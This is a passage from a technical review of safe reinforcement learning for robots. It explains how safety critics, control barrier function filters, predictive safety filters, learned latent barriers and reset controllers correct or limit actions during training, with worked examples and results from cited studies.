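SQRL needs a setting where the robot can fail harmlessly first. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, drop this requirement and train a critic that deliberately overestimates risk. They fit the critic by minimizing

$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

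where $y$ is the usual target and $\beta$ sets the amount of caution. The first part lowers the risk estimates of actions in the stored data and raises those of actions that the current policy would choose. For a familiar action the two effects largely cancel out, while an action that the robot has not yet tried gets only the increase.

If the critic rejects a proposal, the algorithm draws up to 100 alternatives from the task policy and executes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if it is still above the threshold. The threshold itself adapts to recent failures:

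$$\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}=(1-\gamma)\,\big(d-\hat V_c\big).$$

Here $d$ is the permitted probability of failure per episode, and $\hat V_c$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=0.03$, a failure rate of 1 percent gives a threshold of 0.0002. A failure rate of 5 percent gives a negative threshold, which no probability can satisfy. The robot then always executes the lowest-risk candidate in the next round. The safeguard can therefore tighten after one bad round, while the multiplier may need many rounds to adjust.

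The multiplier depends on the failure rate measured in the previous round plus the change that the critic predicts for the new policy. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit the size of each policy update, as constrained policy optimization does, and their bound on the failure probability contains the same large term. The critic's overestimation lowers the bound somewhat, but the bound still allows failures.

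In five simulated settings, including a robot arm pushing a block and a four-legged robot learning to walk, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50 percent compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. Constrained policy optimization also came close to zero failures, but later in training. For the walking robot, all methods began with a controller that could already stand. Even with a budget of zero, quite a few failures occurred early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. A pessimistic critic reduces the need for pretraining data but cannot eliminate it.

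Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, also start from scratch, but they put the multiplier inside the safeguard. In their method, SEditor, the task policy proposes an action and a second policy, the safety editor, adds a correction $\Delta a$:

$$a_{\text{exec}}=\operatorname{clip}\big(a_{\text{task}}+2\,\Delta a\big).$$

"Clip" keeps the result within the robot's limits, and the factor 2 lets the editor reverse even the most extreme proposal. There is no trigger. The editor acts at every step and learns to make corrections close to zero when the proposal is already safe. It maximizes

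$$-\max\big(0,\;Q_r(s,a_{\text{task}})-Q_r(s,a_{\text{exec}})\big)-\lambda\,Q_c(s,a_{\text{exec}}).$$

The first term is the reward lost through the correction, and the second is the weighted cost that remains. The task policy maximizes the reward of the corrected action, with no penalty for cost. If it steers a vehicle at an obstacle, the editor can redirect the vehicle around it, and the task policy can continue exploring on the other side. The multiplier is updated from the violations that actually happen and rises if there is more than one per 2,000 steps.

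Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on 12 simulated navigation tasks and 2 car-racing tasks. They scored each method by comparing its task performance with that of an unconstrained learner, and reduced the score in proportion if violations exceeded the target. SEditor averaged 1.10, compared with 0.67 for a single Lagrangian policy with a network twice the usual size, so extra network capacity does not explain the difference. On some tasks, SEditor had up to 200 times fewer violations than the unconstrained learner with similar success.

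However, the score covers only the last tenth of training. The editor starts untrained, so it offers little protection early on, when a physical robot needs it most. Yu and colleagues recommend using the method to train in simulation before transfer to a robot, or in settings where the robot is protected from damage.

They also gave the multiplier a much larger step size than the policies, so that continued violations would raise it quickly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, recommend the opposite, because large multiplier steps could make Lagrangian methods perform much worse in their experiments. The right step size probably depends on what the multiplier controls and which cost is used to update it.

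### Calculating a correction

A safeguard can also calculate a correction to the proposed action instead of drawing a new one or training a second policy. The 2018 Safety Layer is an early example. *GUARD* (2023) describes it as using a linear model to predict the next step's cost, then picking the action closest to the proposed one that keeps this cost within its limit. Because the layer predicts only one step ahead, it can miss dangers that build up over time.

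Zhang and colleagues instead use a critic that estimates long-term cost. Their method, the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), first trains the task policy to minimize

$$-Q_r\big(s,\pi(s)\big)+\kappa\,\max\big(0,\;Q_c(s,\pi(s))-\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}\big).$$

The weight $\kappa$ replaces the multiplier but stays fixed, at 5 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They show that the optimum is the same as with an adaptive multiplier if $\kappa$ is at least the largest multiplier any state requires. Nobody knows that value in advance, but on the one task where they varied $\kappa$, all sufficiently large values gave almost the same results. A fixed weight also avoids the slow rise from zero and the oscillations of an adaptive multiplier.

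If the critic still rates the proposed action as too risky, USL changes it in small steps:

$$a^{k+1}=a^{k}-\frac{\eta}{Z_k}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial a^{k}}\max\big(0,\;Q_c(s,a^{k})-\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}\big).$$

The derivative shows which change to the action reduces the estimated cost fastest, and $Z_k$ scales each step so that no part of the action changes by more than $\eta=0.05$. USL takes at most 20 steps, which is enough to lower a motor command from full power to zero, and stops early if the estimated cost falls to the limit.

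Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty and the correction separately, which few studies of hybrids do. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running but incurred a cost whenever it exceeded a speed limit.

| Version | Reward per episode | Steps with a cost, final policy | Steps with a cost, all of training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Penalty and correction | 966 | 0.63% | 0.63% |
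| Penalty only | 1,016 | 5.05% | 2.53% |
| Correction only | 989 | 38.87% | 13.25% |
| Neither | 1,382 | 95.34% | 62.56% |

The correction alone did badly because a policy trained only on reward proposed actions far from any safe one, and the correction's small steps often failed to reach one. With the penalty, the proposals were already close to safe, and the correction removed most of the remaining violations. In a second task, where a drone had to follow a path, the final policy's cost rate was 24 percent with neither part, below 1 percent with either alone, and 0.09 percent with both. A penalty therefore seems to help most when the safeguard can make only limited corrections and the unconstrained behavior is far from safe.

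In a task where a simulated arm pushed a cube, 1.56 percent of USL's training steps had a cost, compared with 6.17 percent for Recovery RL and 10.37 percent for a Lagrangian learner. The repeated corrections make USL about five times slower than an unprotected policy, but it ran at 400 decisions per second on a desktop computer. Its stated aim is a safe final policy, and it does not try to prevent every violation during training.

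Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, calculate the correction in one step, using a model of the robot. They start with a conventional controller that makes an arm follow a planned movement, and the task policy adds a limited amount of torque. A neural network learns a Lyapunov function $V$, which is zero when the system is exactly where it should be and positive otherwise. The safety condition is

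$$\dot V+\rho V\le 0,$$

which requires $V$ to shrink at a rate of at least $\rho$. Here $\dot V$ is the rate at which $V$ changes. For a robot arm, $\dot V$ depends linearly on the torque $\tau$, so the condition takes the form $b^\top\tau\le c$, where $b$ and $c$ follow from the current state. The nearest permitted torque is then

$$\tau_{\text{exec}}=\tau_{\text{task}}-\frac{\max\big(0,\;b^\top\tau_{\text{task}}-c\big)}{\lVert b\rVert^2}\,b .$$

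For a single joint with $b=2$ and $c=4$, a proposed torque of 5 breaks the condition because $2\times5=10$ exceeds 4. The formula subtracts $(10-4)/4\times2=3$, leaving a torque of 2, which meets the condition exactly because $2\times2=4$.

During training, a multiplier penalizes violations of the same condition and rises when their average size exceeds a budget. The paper presents this penalty as the training-time constraint and the projection as the run-time one, but its algorithm also applies the projection at every training step. The accompanying code calculates the multiplier's cost after the projection has corrected the torque, so the multiplier responds only to violations that the projection did not remove.

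On a simulated two-joint arm carrying 0.4 kg, the method reduced tracking error by 41 percent under normal friction and by 24 percent under strong friction. But across eight payloads and both friction levels, it beat the conventional controller in only 3 of 16 conditions. With no payload and normal friction, the error rose from 0.5 to 22 radians. Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace this failure to the division by $\lVert b\rVert^2$. When $b$ is close to zero, the torque has almost no effect on $V$, and the formula can turn a small numerical error into a very large correction.

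Resuming training from an earlier checkpoint caused another problem in a simulation of a seven-joint Franka arm. The projection changed about 70 percent of actions under each of the nine reward settings tested, compared with 36 percent in a fresh training run. The Lyapunov function had adapted to the old policy, so the projection kept pulling the new policy back toward the old one. Cirrincione and Fagiolini advise retraining the function from scratch whenever the reward or the task changes. None of their comparisons isolates the multiplier's contribution.

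### Blending instead of switching

A safeguard that replaces an action outright can leave the task policy with little to learn from. The result no longer depends on the proposal, so a slightly better proposal and a much worse one lead to the same outcome. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, address this with a method called AutoSafe, which gradually blends the task policy's action with that of a safe controller:

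$$a_{\text{exec}}=(1-w)\,a_{\text{task}}+w\,a_{\text{safe}},\qquad w=\frac{e^{\,p(1-m)}-1}{e^{\,p}-1}.$$

The safety margin $m$ is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary. AutoSafe learns $p$, which sets how late the safe controller intervenes. With $p=5$, the safe controller's weight $w$ is about 8 percent at a margin of 0.5, about 60 percent at 0.1 and 100 percent at the boundary, so the hard takeover remains as a last resort. Blending also reduces random exploration near the boundary because it multiplies the task policy's noise by $1-w$. The paper writes this weight as $\lambda$, but AutoSafe has no Lagrange multiplier.

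AutoSafe had no violations in five runs on each of four simulated tasks. In the drone task, a safeguard that switched abruptly to the safe controller averaged 50 violations and a reward of 17.5, while AutoSafe averaged a reward of 741. On a simpler task, regulating blood glucose, neither had any violations and abrupt switching earned slightly more reward. A Lagrangian learner averaged more than 260,000 violations in the drone task. This comparison is uneven because AutoSafe began with a safe controller built from a model of the system, while the Lagrangian learner had to learn safe behavior by itself.

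Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart-pole, a cart that moves back and forth to balance a pole. In three runs at 50 control steps per second, performance improved without unsafe behavior, and the safe controller's weight declined. A cart-pole is much simpler than a drone or a legged robot, however.

A designer could add a multiplier to AutoSafe, for instance to limit energy use, because the blend leaves the learning objective unchanged. Cao and colleagues did not try this, so AutoSafe is the only one of the six designs without a cost penalty. It is also the only one that its developers tested on hardware.

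| Design | Trigger | Corrective action | Role of the multiplier | Hardware test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL | Critic's risk estimate for the action | Choose another sampled action, or the least risky one | Penalizes predicted risk in the task policy | No |
| Conservative Safety Critics | Pessimistic risk estimate, with a threshold that depends on recent failures | Resample up to 100 times, then take the least risky action | Penalizes measured failures plus predicted change | No |
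| SEditor | None; acts at every step | Add a learned correction | Weighs cost against lost reward in the safety editor | No |
| USL | Critic's cost estimate for the action | Up to 20 small corrections | A fixed penalty replaces it | No |
| Learned Lyapunov shielding | Proposed torque breaks the Lyapunov condition | Nearest permitted torque | Penalizes violations of the same condition | No |
| AutoSafe | Safety margin, with a hard takeover at the boundary | Blend with a safe controller | None | Cart-pole, three runs |

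## How does a control barrier function correct actions during training?

The safety critics in Recovery RL and SQRL learn what is dangerous from recorded violations. A control barrier function $h(x)$ doesn't need this data, because the designer defines it in advance as a function of the robot's state $x$. If this function and the model of the robot's dynamics are right, a safety filter that uses them can protect the robot as soon as training starts.

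### The barrier condition

In continuous time, the filter permits an action $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u)\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h(x).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive rate constant that the designer chooses. The condition allows $h$ to fall quickly far inside the safe set, where $h$ is large, but not to fall at all at the edge, where $h$ is zero. If a robot starts in the safe set and always meets the condition, then $h(t)\ge e^{-\alpha t}h(0)\ge 0$, so the robot stays in the set.

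A learner acts in steps of length $\Delta t$, and the corresponding condition is

$$h(x_{k+1})\;\ge\;(1-\alpha\,\Delta t)\,h(x_k),$$

with $\alpha\,\Delta t$ no greater than 1. At each step, $h$ may lose at most the fraction $\alpha\,\Delta t$ of its value.

The filter looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

$$u_{\text{exec}}=\arg\min_{u}\;\lVert u-u_{\text{task}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x),\;\; u\in\mathcal U,$$

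where $\mathcal U$ is the set of actions that the motors can produce. For many robots $\dot h$ depends linearly on the action. The problem is then a quadratic program, meaning that it minimizes a squared distance under linear conditions, and standard solvers handle it quickly.

Suppose a robot's distance from a wall, $h$, is 0.1 m, the policy directly controls its speed toward the wall, and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. The policy proposes 0.5 m/s, which would make $\dot h=-0.5$, but the condition $\dot h\ge-\alpha h$ allows no less than $-2\times0.1=-0.2$. The nearest permitted speed is 0.2 m/s, so the robot moves at that speed instead. With 50 steps a second, it is 0.096 m from the wall after one step, and the limit drops to 0.192 m/s. After one second, the robot is still about 1.3 cm away. At any distance above 0.25 m, the filter would not have changed the proposed speed. If the robot approaches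 at an angle, the filter slows only the part of the motion directed at the wall, and the robot slides along it.

The length of the time step matters because if the robot held 0.2 m/s for 0.6 seconds before the next check, it would cover 0.12 m and hit the wall.

### When no safe action exists

The wall example assumes a robot that can change its speed instantly. If it can brake at no more than 1 m/s², it needs $0.5^2/(2\times1)=0.125$ m to stop from 0.5 m/s. At that speed, a collision is unavoidable when the robot is 0.1 m from the wall, even though the distance is still positive.

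Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, distinguishes a candidate barrier function from a valid one. Any smooth function that is non-negative only in currently safe states is a candidate. It is valid only if every state in the claimed safe set has some action within the motors' limits that meets the barrier condition. Kim argues that many robotics papers prove their guarantee for valid functions and then use a candidate without checking that it is valid.

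Inertia causes a second difficulty. If the policy controls acceleration, its action has no immediate effect on the distance, so the barrier condition does not contain the action at all. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that even unlimited motor power does not help here. The usual solution is a high-order barrier function, which applies the condition twice:

$$\psi=\dot h+\alpha_1 h,\qquad \dot\psi\ge-\alpha_2\,\psi .$$

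For the wall, $\psi\ge0$ is the earlier speed limit, and the second condition restricts how fast the robot may approach that limit. Acceleration now appears in the second condition, but the robot may still be unable to brake hard enough to satisfy it.

Kim tested this in simulation with ten obstacles and 100 trials per setting. A robot with direct speed control never collided, even with a crude rule that only required the next position to be free. When the robot had inertia, the crude rule led to collisions in 87 to 93 percent of trials. The high-order barrier prevented all collisions when both rate constants were 1 or 2. At 5, which lets the robot approach obstacles faster and brake later, 50 to 82 percent of trials ended in a collision, depending on the top speed. The quadratic program was unsolvable in at most 8 percent of trials at any setting, so most of these collisions occurred while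 the solver was still finding solutions. Experiments on robots with direct speed control are therefore weak evidence about heavier, faster machines.

A valid control barrier function is hard to find. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (2023) notes that reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a robot can still avoid failure, can find one in principle. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which makes it infeasible for a humanoid.

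Many filters handle an unsolvable program by adding a slack variable, which allows the condition to be violated but applies a very large penalty. The robot then takes the least bad action available. The designer still needs to know why the program failed. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that general-purpose solvers make it difficult to tell whether the motors are too weak or the solver failed to converge, and proposes a method that determines which is the case in a fixed number of steps.

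The filter can also keep the robot from reaching its goal. If the goal lies behind an obstacle and the policy heads straight for the goal, the nearest permitted action is to approach the obstacle slowly and stop there. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list such deadlocks, along with cases where the filter's optimization problem has no solution, as the main open problems of barrier filters in reinforcement learning.

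### When the model is wrong

Suppose the floor slopes slightly toward the wall, so the robot approaches it 0.05 m/s faster than the model predicts. The filter permits a speed of $2h$, but the true speed is $2h+0.05$. The robot crosses the safe boundary and would settle 2.5 cm beyond it, where the filter's command to retreat at 0.05 m/s cancels the drift. In general, the overshoot is at most the error in speed divided by $\alpha$. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) proves this bound for robots with direct speed control. A designer who can limit the model error can place the boundary a few centimeters before the wall.

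Large errors in the dynamics model can disable the filter. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that learns its own dynamics model and adds a safety margin for the model's error. On a simulated cart-pole, the error was about 0.001, and the barrier value rose above zero within 20,000 steps and stayed there. On two simulated running robots with a speed limit, the error was so large that the filter never took effect, and the barrier value stayed far below zero throughout training.

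### Learning the model and remembering past corrections

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first method to combine barrier filters with model-free reinforcement learning. The method starts from a rough model and learns its error with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns both a prediction and its uncertainty. The filter then assumes the error is at the unfavorable end of the confidence interval, for instance two standard deviations from the prediction.

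On the sloping floor, the Gaussian process might estimate a drift of 0.05 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s. The filter then assumes a drift of $0.05+2\times0.02=0.09$ m/s and lowers the maximum commanded speed from 0.2 to 0.11 m/s. Once more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.005 m/s, the maximum rises to 0.14 m/s.

The learner also has to find out that the filter changed its action. If the policy proposes 0.5 m/s and the filter subtracts 0.3, an ordinary update would improve the policy around 0.5 m/s, a speed at which the robot never drove. Cheng and colleagues instead add up the corrections from all earlier rounds of training and include them in the next proposal:

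$$u_k=\underbrace{u^{\text{RL}}_{k}+\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}u^{\text{CBF}}_{j}}_{\text{proposal}}+\underbrace{u^{\text{CBF}}_{k}}_{\text{new correction}} .$$

In the next round, the proposal starts from $0.5-0.3=0.2$ m/s, so learning continues around the action that the robot executed. Storing every old policy and re-solving every old quadratic program would take too long, so a second neural network is trained to reproduce the sum. This approximation affects only the proposal, which the current filter still checks, so the safety guarantee remains, but a guarantee on the policy's improvement is lost.

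Cheng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems. In the first, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, and the starting model overstated its mass and length by 40 percent. The pendulum never left the safe range. The filter held it near the edge of that range under the first policy and no longer intervened by the end of training. In the second, the fourth car in a line of five had to save fuel while staying at least 2 m from its neighbors. There were no violations with the filter, while almost all trials without it included collisions, even late in training. One of the two learning algorithms never found a good driving policy, but the filter still kept its car safe.

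The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and it assumes a valid safe set. If the motors are too weak to meet the barrier condition, the robot may leave the intended set by an amount that depends on the largest slack.

### CBF-RL: filter in training, no filter afterwards

A policy trained behind a filter may come to depend on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as the weakness of filtering during training, and recommends adding safety losses or barrier margins to the learning objective so that the policy proposes safe actions itself. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) both filters actions during training and adds safety terms to the objective, with the aim of removing the filter afterward.

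Yang and colleagues train in simulation only. Thousands of simulated robots run in parallel, and solving a quadratic program for each one at every step would be slow. With a single barrier condition and no motor limits, however, the program has a closed-form solution. Writing $\mathbf v$ for the velocity, $\mathbf a=\nabla h$ for the direction in which $h$ grows fastest and $b=-\alpha h$ for the limit, the filtered velocity is

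$$\mathbf v_{\text{safe}}=\mathbf v_{\text{task}}+\frac{\max\big(0,\;b-\mathbf a^\top\mathbf v_{\text{task}}\big)}{\lVert\mathbf a\rVert^2}\,\mathbf a .$$

This has the same form as Cirrincione and Fagiolini's torque correction, but when $h$ is a distance, $\mathbf a$ has length 1, so the division causes no trouble.

The formula comes from the continuous-time condition, but the simulator moves in steps, which introduces an error. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a robot with direct speed control, this error stays bounded and approaches zero as the steps get shorter. They consider steps of 0.01 seconds or less short enough in practice.

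When there are several obstacles, the barrier function uses the distance to the nearest one, so the filter still handles one condition at a time. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) presents a faster algorithm that makes training with several simultaneous conditions practical.

The second component is an extra reward term, which is zero for a safe proposal and negative otherwise:

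$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min\big(\mathbf a^\top\mathbf v_{\text{task}}-b,\;0\big)+\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf v_{\text{task}}-\mathbf v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)-1 .$$

The first part measures how far the proposal breaks the barrier condition, and the rest measures how much the filter changed the proposal. In the wall example, the first part is $-0.5+0.2=-0.3$. With $\sigma=0.5$, as in the navigation experiments, the rest is $e^{-0.36}-1\approx-0.30$. Those experiments multiply the sum by 100, so the policy loses about 60 points for the proposal, even though the filter prevented the collision. Driving toward the goal at full speed earns at most 20 points per step.

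The weight of 100 serves the same purpose as a Lagrange multiplier, but like the penalty in USL, it stays fixed even if it is too high or too low. CBF-RL also has no cost budget.

Yang and colleagues tested the two components separately on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Filter kept after training | Filter removed |
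|---|---:|---:|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy that had never had one, because its training had never included the consequences of the bad actions it proposed. The reward term fixes this and provides almost all of the final policy's safety. The difference between 92.7 and 91.9 percent is small enough to be chance. The filter's contribution was clearer when the researchers randomly disturbed the robot's movements. Without a filter, the policy trained with both reached 91.7 percent, and the policy trained with only the reward term reached 87.6 percent. The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up learning.

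### From simulation to the Unitree G1

Yang and colleagues then trained walking policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, using 4,096 simulated copies. The policy sets target positions for the 12 leg joints 50 times a second. The barrier functions use much simpler models. For obstacle avoidance, the model treats the robot as a disk moving across the floor, and $h$ is its distance from the nearest obstacle. To keep the robot from catching its toe on stairs, $h$ is the distance between the swinging foot and the front of the next step.

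The policies ran on the physical robot without further training or a filter. The robot located obstacles with a depth camera and steered around them even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It climbed stairs without vision, using only its sense of its own joints and body. It managed 14 cm wooden steps, outdoor concrete stairs and, in the hardest test, 30 cm steps. Under a policy trained without the barrier components, the robot caught its feet on the 30 cm steps and stumbled.

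These results show that the behavior can transfer, but the paper doesn't report how many trials were run on the physical robot or how often it failed. The filter was also used only in simulation, where failures can't damage a robot. For training on hardware, the results show that a filter can keep the robot safe while it learns, but that removing the filter afterwards carries its own risk.

According to *HULK* (2026), which uses the same method to train a humanoid for tasks that require force, the theoretical guarantee does not cover the approximate training filter or the unfiltered policy. In a later comparison using a simulated crowd of 20 moving obstacles, Kim found that a policy without any barrier component collided in 19.4 percent of episodes. A reward term modeled on CBF-RL reduced this to 15.6 percent, while a run-time filter alone helped more, reducing it to 10.8 percent. Using both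 reduced it to 9.8 percent. Kim suggests that collisions remained partly because the barrier conditions for different obstacles can conflict.

Gadipudi and colleagues reimplemented CBF-RL with a different learning algorithm and removed the filter after training. A single simulated robot with inertia collided in 3 to 4 percent of episodes, while 23 to 67 percent of episodes with three robots included a collision. Among four obstacles, the three robots rarely reached their goals, because every route passed close to an obstacle or another robot, which the reward term penalized. Without the reward term, 98 percent of episodes included a collision.

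Their method instead trains the policy only on executed actions. It also generates artificial near-collision states, which a filtered robot rarely visits, and teaches the policy to imitate the filter in those states. Without a filter, policies that observed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. The group also flew them on small Crazyflie drones.

### Looking several steps ahead

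A barrier condition concerns only the present rate of change. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) argues that this can be too narrow for failures that develop over many steps, such as a loss of balance after a push. A predictive safety filter plans ahead instead. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, define it as an optimization over a whole sequence of actions:

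$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\lVert u_0-u_{\text{task}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in\mathcal X,\;\; u_i\in\mathcal U,\;\; x_N\in\mathcal S_f .$$

The model $f$ predicts the robot's next state, and $\mathcal X$ is the set of allowed states. The terminal set $\mathcal S_f$ contains states in which a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely, such as standing still away from the wall. Like the planner in Recovery RL, the filter executes only the first action and then plans again. If it finds no new plan, the robot follows the rest of the old one, which still ends in the terminal set.

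The robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 0.08 m to stop from 0.4 m/s. A predictive filter can therefore allow 0.4 m/s at 0.1 m from the wall, as long as the rest of the plan is to brake. The barrier condition with $\alpha=2$ allowed 0.2 m/s at that distance.

This approach does not require an explicit description of the whole safe set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that a state counts as safe if a backup plan exists, so the terminal set can be small and simple. But the filter has to solve a larger optimization problem at every step. This problem is a quadratic program only if the dynamics and limits are linear. For most robots, it is harder and may have several local solutions. The guarantee also depends on the model. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that minor deviations can leave the filter without a solution. They add a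 second optimization problem, which always has a solution, to steer the system back to where the filter works.

Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, used a predictive filter to train a simulated car to drift through a bend at 60 km/h with its rear tires sliding. The policy chooses how sharply the car should turn and estimates the road's grip, while a conventional controller operates the steering and drive. The filter predicts the car's motion over the next 10 steps and adjusts the turn to keep the predicted position within 1.5 m of the car's path.

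Early in training, the filter corrected the policy heavily, but the car still drifted further off the path, and episodes ended early when the error exceeded 5 m. Two simplifications may explain this. The filter assumes that speed, slip angle and rotation stay constant over its horizon, and its optimization has no terminal set, so a plan can look safe for 10 steps but leave the car with no safe way to continue.

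As training continued, the policy proposed better actions and the filter's corrections became smaller. Compared with a policy trained without a filter, the finished system, including its filter, had a 26 percent smaller average distance from the path and a 42 percent smaller heading error. Training took 19 hours and 15 minutes with the filter and 16 hours and 43 minutes without it. Although the filter improved learning, the early episodes would have been accidents on a real car.

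### Barriers learned from camera images

All of these filters need a state in which someone can write down what is safe. But when a robot lifts an open bag of candy, nobody can give a formula for how close it is to spilling any. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, learn the barrier function from camera images instead. A neural network compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how actions change it.

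People label recorded images as safe or failed, because it is easier to see that candy has spilled than to judge how close it is to spilling. A network uses these labels to learn a margin function $\ell(z)$, which is positive for safe latent states $z$ and negative for failures. Reinforcement learning then computes a safety value $Q(z,a)$ from this margin, which is the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it takes action $a$ now and then acts as safely as possible. The filter uses this value as a barrier function and requires that it not fall too fast.

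Because the labels only separate safe images from unsafe ones, a network trained on them tends to return nearly the same high value for every safe image and to drop abruptly at the boundary. In the wall example, such a margin might be 1 at a distance of 1 m, still 1 at 5 cm, and −1 on contact. The safety value then has the same shape, so a gentle and a reckless action look equally safe until the last moment, when it may be too late for a small correction.

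LatentCBF addresses this by adding a penalty during training, using the same labels. The algorithm picks points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states and penalizes the margin function unless its slope at those points is close to a chosen value. The margin then declines gradually from safe to failed states. Nakamura and colleagues prove that the safety value's steepness is at most a constant multiple of the margin's, so a smooth margin ensures a smooth value.

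LatentCBF trains its safety value on data drawn half from the task policy and half from a cautious backup policy. Earlier methods trained mostly on the backup policy's actions, although the filter has to judge the task policy's actions. In a task that involves grasping a bag, for example, the backup policy might never grasp it. To choose an action, LatentCBF scores thousands of candidates in about 10 milliseconds and executes the permitted one closest to the action the task policy proposed.

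In a simulated driving task, the penalty reduced the largest jump in the margin by 86 percent. With the penalty, the average correction was 45 percent smaller than with a filter that switches abruptly to the backup policy. Without the penalty, it was 13 percent smaller. But these two percentages use different switching filters as baselines. The average correction itself was 1.1 with the penalty and 1.3 without it, a much smaller difference.

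The test on a Franka robot arm was more decisive. The arm had to pick up the open bag in 60 trials per method, from three starting positions.

| Filter | Lifted without spilling | Stalled | Spilled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Abrupt switch to the backup policy | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Barrier filter without the slope penalty | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| LatentCBF | 80% | 20% | 0% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but only LatentCBF turned failures into successes. With the other two, the robot stalled instead. Most of LatentCBF's remaining stalls happened when a correction moved the arm into a position that was not in the task policy's training data. The task policy was already trained and did not change during these trials, so the experiment does not show how a policy would learn while such a filter corrected its actions. Nakamura and colleagues give no formal safety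 guarantee, because the latent states, the predictions and the safety value all come from learned networks.

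## What do reset and stand-up controllers add when legged robots learn?

Most failures of a legged robot are falls. A stand-up controller makes falls less disruptive to training, but unlike a safeguard that acts before a fall, it does not make them less frequent.

How much a stand-up controller helps depends on the robot's weight. For a light robot, a fall mainly wastes time. At 12 seconds per stand-up, recovering from 100 falls takes 20 minutes, which is tolerable if no one has to be in the room. For a heavy humanoid, the main problem is the impact, which has already happened when the stand-up controller starts.

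### Checking that the robot can get back

A reset controller can also work preventively if the robot can estimate whether a reset would succeed. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then returns the robot to a starting state. The reset policy has its own reward, which is high near the starting state, for instance when the robot stands upright. Both policies learn off-policy, so each can use data the other collected.

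The reset policy's critic, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, estimates how much reset reward the robot would collect if it took action $a$ now and then followed the reset policy. Before the robot executes a proposed action, the algorithm compares this estimate with a threshold $Q_{\min}$. If the estimate is lower, the reset policy takes control instead. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort. Recovery RL later used a similar check, but its critic estimates the risk of a violation rather than the reset reward.

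In their continuous control experiments, rewards lay between 0 and 1 and the discount was 0.99, so $Q_{\text{reset}}$ could range from 0 to 100. Suppose the reset reward is 0 until the robot stands and 1 at every step after that. If standing up takes $k$ steps, then $Q_{\text{reset}}=100\times0.99^k$. The usual threshold of 10 allows actions after which the robot can stand up within 229 steps, while a threshold of 80 allows only 22. But an action that leaves only a 10 percent chance of immediate recovery also just passes the threshold of 10.

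A critic can be badly wrong about states the robot has never visited. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train 20 critics with different starting values and abort if any critic's estimate falls below the threshold. With a single critic, a simulated arm failed to learn to push a puck to a goal and still needed many manual resets.

If the reset policy fails several times in a row, the algorithm triggers a manual reset. In the pushing task, the method eventually earned the same reward as a learner with a manual reset after every episode, with half as many manual resets. In another task, where a simulated two-legged "cheetah" ran along a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many manual resets and earned more reward, probably because the ordinary learner spent much of its time at the bottom of the cliff.

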